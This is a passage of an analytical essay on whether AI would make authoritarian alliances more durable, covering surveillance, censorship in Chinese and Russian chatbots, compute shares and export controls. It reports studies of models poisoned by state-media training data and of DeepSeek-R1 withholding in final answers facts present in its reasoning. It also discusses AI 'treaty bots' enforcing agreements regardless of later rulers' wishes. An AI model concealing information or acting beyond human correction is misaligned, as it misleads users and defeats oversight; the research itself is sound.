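Surveillance at home does not reduce the other risks to an alliance. At the invented rates used here, an alliance between two regimes that never changed hands would still have a half-life of only 23 years. Preventing changes of support base would help much more if they caused most broken alliances. But Leeds and Savun found that power shifts were associated with a steep rise in violations, which suggests that the other risks are at least substantial.

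### Less fear of revolt, less need of allies

Much of the help autocracies give one another is for dealing with their own publics, as in Bahrain. AI surveillance could make that help less valuable. Suppose a rescue from an uprising would be worth 12 to a ruler, and he has a 10 per cent chance of needing one each year. A reliable promise of rescue is then worth 1.2 a year to him. If AI reduces the chance to 2 per cent, the promise is worth only 0.24. If he had been giving up 0.5 a year in favours in return for the promise, he would now do better to stop.

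His partners would also have less reason to help him. If autocracies help one another mainly because uprisings can spread, as Debre suggests, a government that could contain its own public with AI would have less to fear from an uprising next door. Operation Condor lost much of its purpose in a similar way.

There are two reasons to doubt that AI surveillance would dissolve every coalition. First, some autocracies cooperate mainly because they fear foreign armies, which domestic surveillance does not weaken. Second, a regime might depend on an ally for the surveillance itself. It would then need constant updates from that ally instead of occasional troops, at least until it could run equally good systems on its own.

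### When longer regimes give longer coalitions

The argument from lasting regimes to lasting coalitions works under some conditions and fails under others.

| | Alliance likely to last longer | Little gain, or a shorter alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds power | The same party or family, including after a succession | One ruler who no longer needs his party or army |
| Threat that unites the members | A foreign enemy | Revolts that each member can now stop alone |
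| Source of the surveillance AI | An ally whose help remains hard to replace | The regime itself, or several competing suppliers |
| What would otherwise end the alliance | A new group taking power | Quarrels between rulers, or a shift in power |

China and North Korea come closest to meeting the first two conditions. The Communist Party in China and the Kim family in North Korea have each kept control through several changes of leader, and both governments regard the United States as a threat. AI that helped both governments survive would probably help their alliance survive too, although they have often distrusted each other and North Korea has tried hard not to depend on China.

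Russia is a less certain partner for China. Putin, who is 74, has much more personal control than a typical party leader, and it is unclear who would choose his successor. AI surveillance might help keep him in office for another decade, and the partnership could continue for as long as he wanted it. But the longer he ruled with no organisation able to restrain him, the less China could infer from his record about what the next Russian ruler would do.

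## Would AI control of information make rulers better partners or worse ones?

AI could affect what authoritarian rulers and their publics learn about partner states. It can help rulers hide quarrels with partners from their publics, which makes cooperation easier, but heavy censorship can also leave the rulers themselves badly informed. Researchers have measured how AI censors and slants political information, but not how this affects alliances, so that part of the argument rests on reasoning and a few historical cases.

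### How AI censors and persuades

In September 2025, a live broadcast of a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese authorities asked media platforms to retract the clip and suppressed discussion of it at home. One user of WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, reported that a colleague never received his joke about Xi and immortality. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) explains that AI systems scan posts on the big Chinese platforms in real time, while human reviewers decide the ambiguous cases.

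Chatbots allow censorship before an answer is even written. Chinese developers must test a public chatbot on 2,000 questions and show that it handles at least 90 per cent of them acceptably, by refusing or by staying within approved limits. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, and the five others less than 3 per cent. The lowest Chinese figure came from a model released before China's rules took effect in August 2023. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so weaker technology does not explain it. Some answers were false, such as one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

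Russian AI censorship can be cruder. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) describes a video in which Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, wrote a truthful answer about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, and then replaced it with a refusal.

AI can also write propaganda, though a heavily censored model may be poorly suited to it. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether 19 models will help with influence operations. The Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones, partly because they also refused to write criticism of China that appears in mainstream reporting. A government that controls its own model could remove such limits.

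### Whose rule does an exported model protect?

A Chinese chatbot's restrictions may protect the Chinese government much better than they protect a friendly dictator who adopts it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity on 18 topics. They changed only the names of the cities and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, the United States or an invented place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China.

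Refusals also depended more on whether a request would help people organise than on whether it criticised the government. If the pattern holds for other foreign countries, a Chinese model that refuses to help plan a rally in Shanghai may help plan one in Tehran or Astana. Liu and colleagues did not test cities in friendly autocracies, so this is an inference.

Questions of fact produced a different pattern. The Slovak think tank CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and about Taiwan separately. Its *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports that two of the models often ignored the country they were asked about and recited Beijing's positions instead. Kimi K2.5 did this in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter, whether or not the country was friendly to China. On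 the ten most affected topics, the four models did so in an average of 24 per cent of answers in English and 59 per cent in Mandarin. CEIAS ran each question only once in each language, used another AI model to score the answers, and reached the models through a service that may add its own instructions.

These results are compatible, because one test asked for practical help and the other for information. They suggest that an exported Chinese model would spare a partner some criticism, but would not promote him and might not stop his opponents from using it to organise. Asked about his treatment of the opposition, for example, the model might respond with a paragraph about non-interference. A ruler who wanted full protection would need to retrain the model or build his own. Russia has its own models, and *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two of them, GigaChat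 and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian.

### One account of events, or several?

Authoritarian governments already share some propaganda. *Testing the Limits*, by Sheives, Cooley and colleagues, lists promoting each other's propaganda in state media aimed at foreign audiences among the ways these governments now support one another. In 2021 China and Russia promised to cooperate on news coverage, according to an agreement found in hacked emails from a Russian state broadcaster and reported by The Intercept in 2022.

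AI can spread the same material without any agreement, because models learn from whatever is on the web. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found 3.1 million documents that matched Chinese state-coordinated media in a widely used collection of training text. These made up 1.64 per cent of the collection's Chinese-language documents, but the share reached 24 per cent among those mentioning political leaders or institutions. They then trained an American model further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

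Chatbots that search the web can also pick up propaganda from the sources they cite. The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* describes a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine. About 18 per cent of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state.

This does not amount to one shared account, because the answers depend heavily on the language of the question. Samokhodskyi asked DeepSeek seven questions about the war. It answered accurately in English and Ukrainian, but used the Kremlin's terms in two of its seven answers in Russian. *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (Russia Matters, 2026) put nine questions to five chatbots in English. DeepSeek named Russia as the country that started the war, while Alice at first declined to answer. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a Chinese model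 does not reliably support Russia's story when asked in languages other than Russian.

Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Across 37 countries, models asked questions in a country's main language gave answers more favourable to its government where the media were less free. This is a correlation, but it fits their training experiment. The pattern implies that Russians will tend to hear Russia's version of events and Chinese people China's. The two versions will match where the governments already agree, as they largely do about the United States, and differ elsewhere.

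### Hiding quarrels or stirring them up

Censorship can help an alliance by hiding its embarrassments and disputes. In July 2020 the Russian embassy in Beijing marked the 160th anniversary of Vladivostok on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and drew angry replies from users who consider the city's land stolen from China. A government that can delete such posts within seconds can more easily overlook the grievance. It can also make a concession to its partner without the public learning that the issue existed.

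But the same government may want its public to be nationalistic, and AI makes nationalist messages easy to produce. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues gave models the Chinese and Soviet versions of 29 disputes between the two countries, including the 1969 fighting on Zhenbao, and asked which version of each was correct.

| Model | Instruction | Chose the Chinese version | Chose the Soviet version |
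|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat-Max (Russian) | None | 45% | 21% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russian) | "You are a Chinese patriot" | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Chinese) | None | 28% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Chinese) | "You are a Chinese patriot" | 79% | 10% |

In the remaining cases, the models rated both versions as right or both as wrong. Neither model favored its own country's version by default, but a short instruction to be patriotic made even the Russian model favor China's. A propaganda office could presumably use such an instruction to make a model favor any country in any dispute. The test does not show whether readers would believe the answers, but Samokhodskyi cites an AI Security Institute study of nearly 77,000 people that found chatbots very effective at changing political opinions.

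A ruler who has spent years telling his public that a neighbour stole its land will find it harder to give way to that neighbour later. Autocrats can partly limit this problem by censoring the anger they have encouraged. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models were less likely to help with organising even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government, which would make it slightly harder for nationalist crowds to form without permission. AI would probably let rulers turn hostility towards a partner up or down more quickly. That would help a coalition whose members want to stay together, but speed up the break if one of them wants to leave.

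### What rulers don't get told

People who report to an authoritarian ruler have reason to tell him what he wants to hear. Officials exaggerate results when their careers depend on them, and citizens who fear punishment keep their complaints to themselves. The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that AI would turn such regimes' concentration of information from a weakness into their decisive advantage.

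Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argued the opposite. If officials falsify the figures a system learns from, its conclusions will be false too. Autocracies also have few independent critics to point out mistakes, so one round of errors can feed the next. The ruler may become more confident, because a false figure from a computer looks more objective than a flattering report from a governor. Farrell later described the article's arguments as "plausibility claims" (*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, 2023).

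The political scientist Eddie Yang has tested part of the argument using 10 million Weibo posts and a Chinese social media company's system for scoring how politically sensitive a post is. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes his main result, that AI censors less accurately where there has been more past censorship and repression. People who censor themselves leave few examples of dissent for the system to learn from. According to Farrell, adding more posts of the same kind barely helped, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped considerably. Law is more sceptical and says that foreign data do not fully make up for the bias.

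Yang and Roberts (2023) point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censored text from autocracies affects AI built in democracies, and that free discussion in democracies improves the AI that autocracies use for repression. A coalition whose members exchanged only their own censored data would therefore be combining datasets with many of the same gaps.

Yang measured how well AI finds forbidden posts but did not measure what rulers know. His test also predates current language models, which have learned from far more uncensored text and may be better at recognising coded jokes. The claim that AI will make rulers more deluded still rests mainly on reasoning.

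### Reading behaviour instead of reports

AI could also let a ruler bypass the people who flatter him by checking their reports against physical evidence. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, told the American ambassador in 2007 that he judged his province's economy by electricity use, rail freight and bank loans because its official output figures were unreliable. The economist Luis Martínez compared reported growth with night-time lights visible from space, and estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about a third.

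Advanced AI could follow many more such traces at once, including payments, fuel deliveries and hospital admissions. If bad news must go through five levels of officials, and each level passes on 80 per cent of it, only about a third reaches the ruler. A system that read the original records could show him much more, even if it missed some.

This reply is strongest for things that leave a physical trace. How people behave while they are afraid is a poor guide to how they would behave if they weren't. Officials can also tamper with records at the source. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts an episode in 2022 in which local officials in Henan reportedly turned angry bank customers' pandemic health codes red so that they could not travel to protest.

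The engineers who build the ruler's system are subordinates too, and may prefer that it not upset him. A model can omit information it has. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics and found facts in its written reasoning that were missing from its final answers, according to CEIAS. A ruler who knew he needed a version without the filter could demand one.

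### Misjudging a partner

Rulers who are badly informed about their own countries can also be badly informed about their allies and enemies. In October 1940 Benito Mussolini's officials assured him that Greece would be easy to defeat. He invaded without Hitler's agreement, the attack soon failed, and Germany sent troops the following spring to rescue its ally.

Stalin signed a non-aggression pact with Germany in 1939 and then misjudged his partner's intentions. In March 1941 Filipp Golikov, his head of military intelligence, passed on reports of a coming German attack but dismissed talk of war that spring as probable disinformation. Stalin's police had shot several of Golikov's predecessors, so Golikov had good reason not to contradict him. Germany invaded in June. More honest reporting might have exposed the planned betrayal, and the pact would then have ended sooner.

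AI will probably be better at judging a partner's strength than its resolve. Satellite images can show how many tanks and trains a partner has, but a personalist ruler may not have decided yet whether to send them. Iran knew roughly what weapons Russia had in 2025, and its officials were still disappointed by how little Russia did.

Political filters could make such mistakes more common. CEIAS asked the four Chinese models about each country's policy on Taiwan, and Qwen failed to give a proper answer 86 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 81 per cent and Kimi 75 per cent. The models tended to give Beijing's position instead. A Chinese official who relied on one of them to learn a partner's position might conclude that the partner agreed with China. Intelligence agencies presumably have better tools, but many people who advise governments use ordinary ones.

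### Partners who spy on one another

Autocracies already spy on their partners. In May 2022 the security company Check Point reported that hackers it linked to China had sent malicious emails to Russian defence research institutes a month after the invasion of Ukraine. In 2023 the security company SentinelOne reported that North Korean hackers had broken into NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a Russian missile maker. In June 2025 The New York Times published details of an internal document in which Russia's security service called China "the enemy" and warned that it was trying to recruit Russian spies and scientists.

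None of this ended the partnerships. Trade between China and Russia grew after 2022, and Russia signed its defence treaty with North Korea the year after SentinelOne's report. The known thefts also seem to have mostly targeted military technology, which a state may want from a friend as much as from an enemy.

AI would make it easier to spy on a partner's intentions, because a spy agency could translate and search millions of stolen messages without thousands of analysts. But betrayals are rare, and a search for rare events produces many false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian make this point about the search for dissidents, and it also applies to allies. Suppose partners plan a betrayal in 2 per cent of years, and an AI system detects 90 per cent of these plans but also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other years. In 1,000 years of partnerships, it would give 18 correct warnings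 and 49 false ones. A ruler who responded to every warning by cutting off technology or courting a rival would mostly be punishing loyal partners. He also could not easily ask the partner to explain, because that would reveal the spying, whereas he could ask if both sides had agreed to the monitoring.

Even perfectly accurate information about partners could shrink a coalition or enlarge it. A ruler might have ten possible partners, five of whom would help in a crisis 90 per cent of the time and five only 30 per cent. If he cannot tell them apart, he expects each to help 60 per cent of the time. If he wants allies who are more than 50 per cent likely to help, he allies with all ten, and better information would make him drop the five unreliable ones. If he needs 70 per cent, he allies with none of them, and better information would lead him to ally with the five reliable ones.

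China, Russia and Iran may be closer to the second case for commitments as serious as a mutual defence pact, since they trade but have not promised to fight for one another. Better knowledge could lead them to promise more, but only if they learned that their partners were more reliable than they now believe.

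## Would the economic and military gains from AI bind members together or drive them apart?

Rulers who trust one another may still end their coalition if one of them gets most of the benefit. Advanced AI would probably make a coalition's leader richer and better armed. The leader could then pay and protect its partners more easily, but it might also need them less. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how fast power shifts and whether the partners can get AI from anyone else.

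### Who has the computing power

AI runs on specialised chips, so computing power is a rough measure of how much AI a country can build and use. *Geopolitics of AI*, a set of estimates from the American research institute Epoch AI, finds that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including Chinese-made chips. A Taiwanese news report on the estimates, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts the American share at 78 per cent for the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

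All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent of the computing power. Europe, Japan and India are among them, so Russia, Iran, North Korea and the Gulf monarchies together probably have much less than China.

| | Computing power and chips | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| China | About 10% of the world's new computing power since 2022, partly from its own chips | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max, ERNIE 5.0, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
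| Gulf monarchies | A small share, mostly American chips under licence | Falcon (United Arab Emirates), ALLaM (Saudi Arabia) |
| Russia | A small share, with no advanced AI chips of its own | GigaChat, YandexGPT |
| Iran and North Korea | Probably very little, because of sanctions | None close to the best |

American export licences give some idea of the scale of AI computing in the Gulf. In November 2025 the United States allowed one Emirati and one Saudi company each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the 60 or so largest AI data centres, three of them in China, have the capacity of about 12 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips. That is 27 per cent of the world total, which is therefore about 44 million. If a Blackwell chip does the work of two and a half H100s, the two licences together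 covered about 0.4 per cent of world capacity. Later licences may have added more.

China is becoming less dependent on American chips. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's summary of industry figures, reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose by 86 per cent to 572,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of rated computing power, although the chips' real performance may not match their ratings.

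These totals also understate China's access to computing power, because they leave out what its companies rent abroad. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China despite American controls. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, that is roughly a million chips.

A coalition of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would start with nearly all its AI in China. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal and North Korea a smaller one, so the four are less unequal in military power than in AI. Even a state that is safe from invasion can depend on a neighbour for most of its software.

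### What China may keep for itself

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) published draft export controls on 40 technologies. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance and state who will receive the technology, in which country and for what purpose.

The draft would ban some exports and require licences for others. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a large model would need a licence if its training took at least 10^26 calculations, if it had at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), or if it ranked among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters.

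However, the treatment of an export depends on how the foreign user gets the technology as well as on what it is:

| What a foreign government might want | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| To download a model that its developer has published openly | Exempt |
| To use a Chinese model through an app or over the internet | Exempt |
| To use a restricted model in a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
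| To run its own copy of a restricted, unpublished model | Licence needed |
| To buy a high-performance agent built for defence or core government work | Banned |

Partners could therefore rent the best Chinese models fairly easily but would need Beijing's permission to own a copy. China could cut off a renter at any time. The ban on defence agents resembles the Soviet refusal to send China a sample atomic bomb. A partner's army might get China's general-purpose models but not the systems China builds for its own forces.

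Open models are the large exception. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks among the ten most capable models, but its developer has already published it, so a partner can keep a copy whatever Beijing later decides. A ministry spokesperson promised automatic licences for companies that want to publish AI technology openly. The draft would give China much more control over its partners if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models.

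Controlling partners may not be the main purpose. The spokesperson said the controls targeted no particular country. 荣 links them to Manus, an AI agent company that developed its product in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to the American company Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. The government was evidently worried about losing technology to the United States, but the same licences would also let it favour some partners over others.

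A Chinese ministry has already promised to make technology exports easier for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, when the technology is for training, sharing or joint rule-making. The founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Venezuela (China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Iran joined as a founding member two weeks later (Press TV's *Iran joins founding states of World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). But Brazil and Indonesia are founders too, so China is not reserving these benefits for autocracies.

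### What would hold the members together

A richer patron state could pay its partners more easily. Before the 2026 war, Iran earned about $31 billion a year by selling oil to China. Replacing all of that income would take about 0.16 per cent of China's annual output of roughly $20 trillion, or 0.08 per cent if AI doubled that output. Gorbachev gave up the threat of force in Eastern Europe partly to save money, and a patron with a booming economy would have less reason to do that.

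China could already afford to give Iran much more than it does. It has held back because of its interests in Washington and the Gulf, which extra wealth would not remove. Money from AI would make more difference to a patron like Russia, which has struggled to help its partners while fighting in Ukraine.

AI could also make military promises easier to keep. In the earlier example of a ruler who promises to rescue another from an uprising, sending troops left him worse off by 8, so he kept his word only if he expected to gain more than that from future cooperation. If he could send drones and robots instead, he would lose fewer soldiers, and the rescue might leave him worse off by only 3. Even an insecure ruler who expected just four more years of cooperation, worth 1 a year, would then do better to help, though he would be no more loyal to his ally than before.

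Economic sanctions might do less harm to a coalition with advanced AI. An AI system could design substitutes for foreign machine parts, write software that Western companies refuse to sell, or run a factory after foreign engineers leave. Members would then have less reason to abandon a sanctioned partner. They would still be vulnerable to sanctions on chips, whose supply chain runs through Taiwan and other places friendly to the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. Chip sanctions could therefore become more effective even as sanctions on most other goods weaken, at least until China can make enough good chips itself.

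Partners might also come to depend on the leader's AI for far more than surveillance. Suppose a country with a $400 billion economy uses AI models running on Chinese computers for a fifth of its economic activity. If China cut off the service for a month and nothing could replace it, the country would lose up to $6.7 billion of output. That is more than 50 times the $125 million in the earlier example of a ruler who had to replace a surveillance system. With a threat that large, China might obtain a military base as well as a vote at the United Nations.

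### What would pull them apart

AI could quickly change the balance of power within a coalition. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that added no chips would lose a tenth of its share in about a month and 70 per cent of it in a year. Computing power is only one part of national power, but it would matter much more if AI did most skilled work.

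*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, while people and institutions would adapt much more slowly. The Soviet Union refused to send China an atomic bomb a little over nine years after the two signed their alliance treaty. If events had moved ten times faster, that gap would have been about eleven months, and their leaders would have needed to renegotiate almost continuously. Progress may be slower than forecast, particularly for weapons that have to be built and tested. But even a much smaller acceleration would leave diplomats with less time than they are used to.

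A coalition's leading state might no longer want what its partners sell if it had advanced AI. North Korea has supplied Russia with soldiers and artillery shells. If automated factories in Russia could produce enough shells and drones, Russia would have much less reason to pay North Korea. Something similar has already happened to Iran, since Russia now makes the Shahed drones it once bought from Iran. Partners would stay valuable longer if they offered something AI cannot easily produce, such as oil, minerals, a port or a location near an enemy.

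Partners may also fear the leader before it has harmed them. Russian officials could accept that China means no harm today and still worry about what it might demand in ten years, when Russian banks and factories might all run on Chinese models. Russia would then have reason to limit its use of Chinese AI now, even at some economic loss. China and the Soviet Union had a similar problem in the 1950s, when Mao saw Soviet offers of joint military projects as attempts at control.

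Outsiders could exploit that fear. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026) points out that the United States and China control most of the infrastructure behind AI. A government that distrusts China will therefore probably look to the United States, which has much more to offer. The think tank IFP estimated that one American rule could have let China import up to a million AI chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year. Washington has since moved towards tighter controls, but a country that could have supplied China on that scale could easily outbid China for a small partner.

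The United Arab Emirates shows how such an offer can work. Its main AI company, G42, had bought equipment from Chinese suppliers, but in late 2023 its chief executive said the company was phasing them out to keep access to American technology. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the next year. The country changed sides only on the technology that mattered most to the United States, without becoming a democracy or breaking with China, which still buys its oil.

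North Korea and Iran currently have no comparable offer, and getting one would probably require them to give up weapons programmes they consider essential to their survival. They are therefore more likely than the Gulf monarchies to stay with China, even on poor terms.

### A bargain before power shifts

A simple example shows why a partner might leave while the leader is still treating it well. Suppose a leader pays its partner 40 this year for military bases and political support. Both expect AI to make the leader so strong that from next year it will pay only 10 a year. The partner uses a discount factor of 0.9, so it values a payment due in a year at 90 per cent of the same payment today, and one due in two years at 81 per cent. A steady yearly payment is then worth ten times the yearly amount if it starts now and nine times if it starts next year.

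An outsider offers the partner 25 a year to change sides, but only if it accepts now.

| Partner's choice | Calculation | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, with payments falling to 10 | 40 + 9 × 10 | 130 |
| Accept the outside offer of 25 | 10 × 25 | 250 |
| Accept the outside offer when dependence has cut its value to 8 | 10 × 8 | 80 |
| Stay, if the leader can bind itself to pay 30 later | 40 + 9 × 30 | 310 |

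The partner leaves if it can get the full 25, even though the leader is paying it 40 today. It stays if it already depends so heavily on the leader's AI that switching would cut the offer's value to 8 a year. It also stays if the leader can make a binding promise to pay 30 a year in the future, though any promise above about 23.3 would be enough.

Dependence and a binding promise both preserve the coalition, but the partner receives only 130 in total under dependence, compared with 310 under the promise. A partner that foresaw this would try to avoid becoming dependent while it still had a choice. Dependence is therefore most likely to hold governments that did not foresee it or never had another supplier.

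The leader could also keep its partner by paying more at the start. It would have to raise the first payment from 40 to 160 to bring the total value of its payments, including later ones, to 250. A very rich leader might manage that, but most of its gains from AI would come later, and it might have to make similar payments to several partners at once.

The outside offer's deadline matters as much as its size. If the offer stayed open, the partner could take the 40 this year and leave next year, for a total of 265. The leader would then have to pay at least 25 a year to keep the partner, and would do so if the partner was still worth that much. A lasting alternative can therefore protect a partner from mistreatment and hold the coalition together. Fast progress in AI is dangerous partly because it can close such alternatives, for instance by making the partner less useful to outsiders too.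 Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure, and some of what they can offer wavering governments may expire when that time runs out.

Whether the partner stays also depends on how much he values the future. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying and leaving are both worth 50. A ruler who expects to lose power soon may value the future less than that, so he takes the 40 and stays. If AI surveillance then made him secure, he would care more about later years and might leave. In this example, helping a member's regime survive could break up the coalition.

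### When one member outgrows the others

The example assumes that the leader still wants something from its partner, but it might eventually want almost nothing. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?*, the researcher Tom Davidson considers whether a country could come to dominate the world economy through growth alone. Davidson's argument depends on growth speeding up as an economy gets larger, which could happen if AI systems and robots built more AI systems and robots. A country slightly ahead would then pull further away, even if the others followed the same path.

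The arithmetic is simple. If two economies follow the same path a year apart, the follower's relative size depends on how much the leader grew in the past year:

| Leader's growth over the year | Size of an economy one year behind |
|---|---|
| 3% | 97% of the leader's |
| 30% | 77% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 900% | 10% |

A one-year delay matters little at today's growth rates but would matter much more if economies doubled every year. One country could come to dominate with slower growth than that if the others did not keep up. A country with 20 per cent of world output that grew by 30 per cent a year, while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent, would produce half the world's output in about six years and 90 per cent in about fifteen.

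Several things could prevent the leader in AI from becoming completely dominant. Followers can copy technology that the leader had to invent, and many good models are free to download. The leader would need land, energy and minerals, some of which other countries own. Rivals could also cut off trade or threaten war before the gap became too large. These obstacles seem to make complete dominance uncertain, but they probably would not stop a large gap from opening within a coalition where one member has nearly all the computing power.

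The United States is more likely than China to outgrow everyone else, judging by current shares of computing power. If it did, a coalition led by China would face a much stronger rival. Its members would have more reason to stay together for protection, but each might also try to make peace with Washington before the others did.

If China did pull far ahead, its coalition could turn into one power with subordinates. A reasonable test of a partner's independence is whether it can refuse an important demand and keep its government. Romania's government survived after refusing to help invade Czechoslovakia in 1968, but the Soviet Union had overthrown Hungary's government for defying it in 1956. Advanced AI could make refusal harder for every partner, because the leading state might be able to shut down a partner's economy without sending troops.

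Obedience of this kind could last a long time. The four allied monarchies in the earlier example had about a 45 per cent chance of lasting ten years together, because all four regimes had to survive. If only the leader's regime had to survive, the chance would be about 82 per cent, assuming the leader could replace any client government that fell. But a change in the leader's policy could end the whole arrangement at once, as happened to the Warsaw Pact.

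Whether this counts as durability depends on how much independence the partners have left. Members that still govern themselves and can refuse some demands form a coalition, even if one of them dominates it. If they can no longer refuse anything important, they are closer to provinces, and the useful question is how long the leader's regime will last. In the historical data, however, Leeds and Savun would count an alliance with an obedient puppet state as continuing, as long as the state remained formally independent.

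### What the alliance record can and cannot tell us

The same data suggest that power shifts are worse for alliances than domestic change. Leeds and Savun found that a power shift raised the risk of a premature end by 88 per cent, while a change of domestic institutions raised it by 53 per cent. If AI prevented a change of institutions but caused a power shift, these estimates imply that the alliance's yearly risk of a premature end would be about 23 per cent higher than without AI. Counting only violations, it would be about 44 per cent higher. On this evidence, AI would weaken alliances more by shifting power between members than it would strengthen them by keeping regimes stable.

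But the record ends in 2001, and there are good reasons to doubt that it applies to AI. These results rely on an index of national power with six components: military spending, soldiers, energy use, iron and steel production, total population and urban population. None of them measures software or computing power directly. If AI made an army twice as effective with the same budget and number of soldiers, every ally would notice, but the index would not change.

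AI could also cause much larger and faster shifts in power than most of those in the record, and Leeds and Savun's yes-or-no measure does not distinguish them from small ones. The study covers only alliances between two countries, whereas a coalition built around Chinese AI would have many members who could join forces against the leader or compete for its favour.

The record may also understate how tightly AI could bind a coalition. Before 2001 a patron could stop sending weapons or fuel, but none could switch off the software that ran an ally's ministries, banks and power stations. A partner that depended on its patron for such software might stay after a power shift that would have ended an older alliance.

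Leeds and Savun found that a power shift multiplied the risk of violation by about 2.5, but that alliances between a major and a minor power had a 59 per cent lower risk than alliances between equals. The two effects nearly cancel when multiplied together. Leeds and Savun classified alliances by the members' status when they signed, so their results do not show whether partners who become unequal later also have a lower risk. If they do, AI would threaten a coalition mostly while the gap in power was opening, when the weaker members could still leave and had begun to see what staying would mean.

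## Could AI make promises between authoritarian rulers enforceable?

A rising power could keep a wavering partner by promising generous payments in later years, but only if the partner believed the promise. No court can make a ruler keep his word, and his successors may not want to keep it. Some researchers think AI systems could enforce an agreement by carrying it out whatever later rulers wanted. As of late 2026, nobody can build a system that can fully do this. Weaker versions are closer to being feasible, but most of them are better at stopping a state from doing something than at making it help an ally.

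### The proposal

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) suggests that states with different aims could agree on a compromise and jointly design AI systems to pursue it. They could then give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce it. The essay describes this as speculative and is mostly about what would be technically feasible, not what governments are likely to do.

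*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two ways countries could use AI to enforce a treaty. They could bind their own automated armies to it, or they could leave enforcement to a third-party "treaty bot". Either arrangement might continue indefinitely, even if both sides later regretted it.

In the earlier example of a naval base exchanged for a promise of troops, the host refused because he expected the promise to fail. If an AI system controlled the troops and would send them regardless of what the other ruler later wanted, the host could accept, and both rulers would gain. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* adds that states without reliable ways to commit themselves waste resources on arms races and miss out on trade.

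But enforcement doesn't help if a ruler doesn't want to make the promise. Russia left mutual defence out of its 2025 treaty with Iran, and would have had even more reason to do so if a machine would send Russian forces automatically. Guaranteed rescue might also encourage an ally to take more risks like Mao's shelling of Jinmen, which he ordered without consulting Khrushchev. AI could therefore help when both sides want a bargain but neither trusts the other to keep it, and there may be few such bargains between Iran and its larger partners.

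### Terms for cases nobody foresaw

Suppose a treaty enforced by an AI system requires members to help one another against any attempt to overthrow a government. If a country's generals remove the president but keep the ruling party in power, as Zimbabwe's did in 2017, the system has to decide whether to rescue the president or recognise his successor, even though the rulers who signed the treaty may never have discussed such a case.

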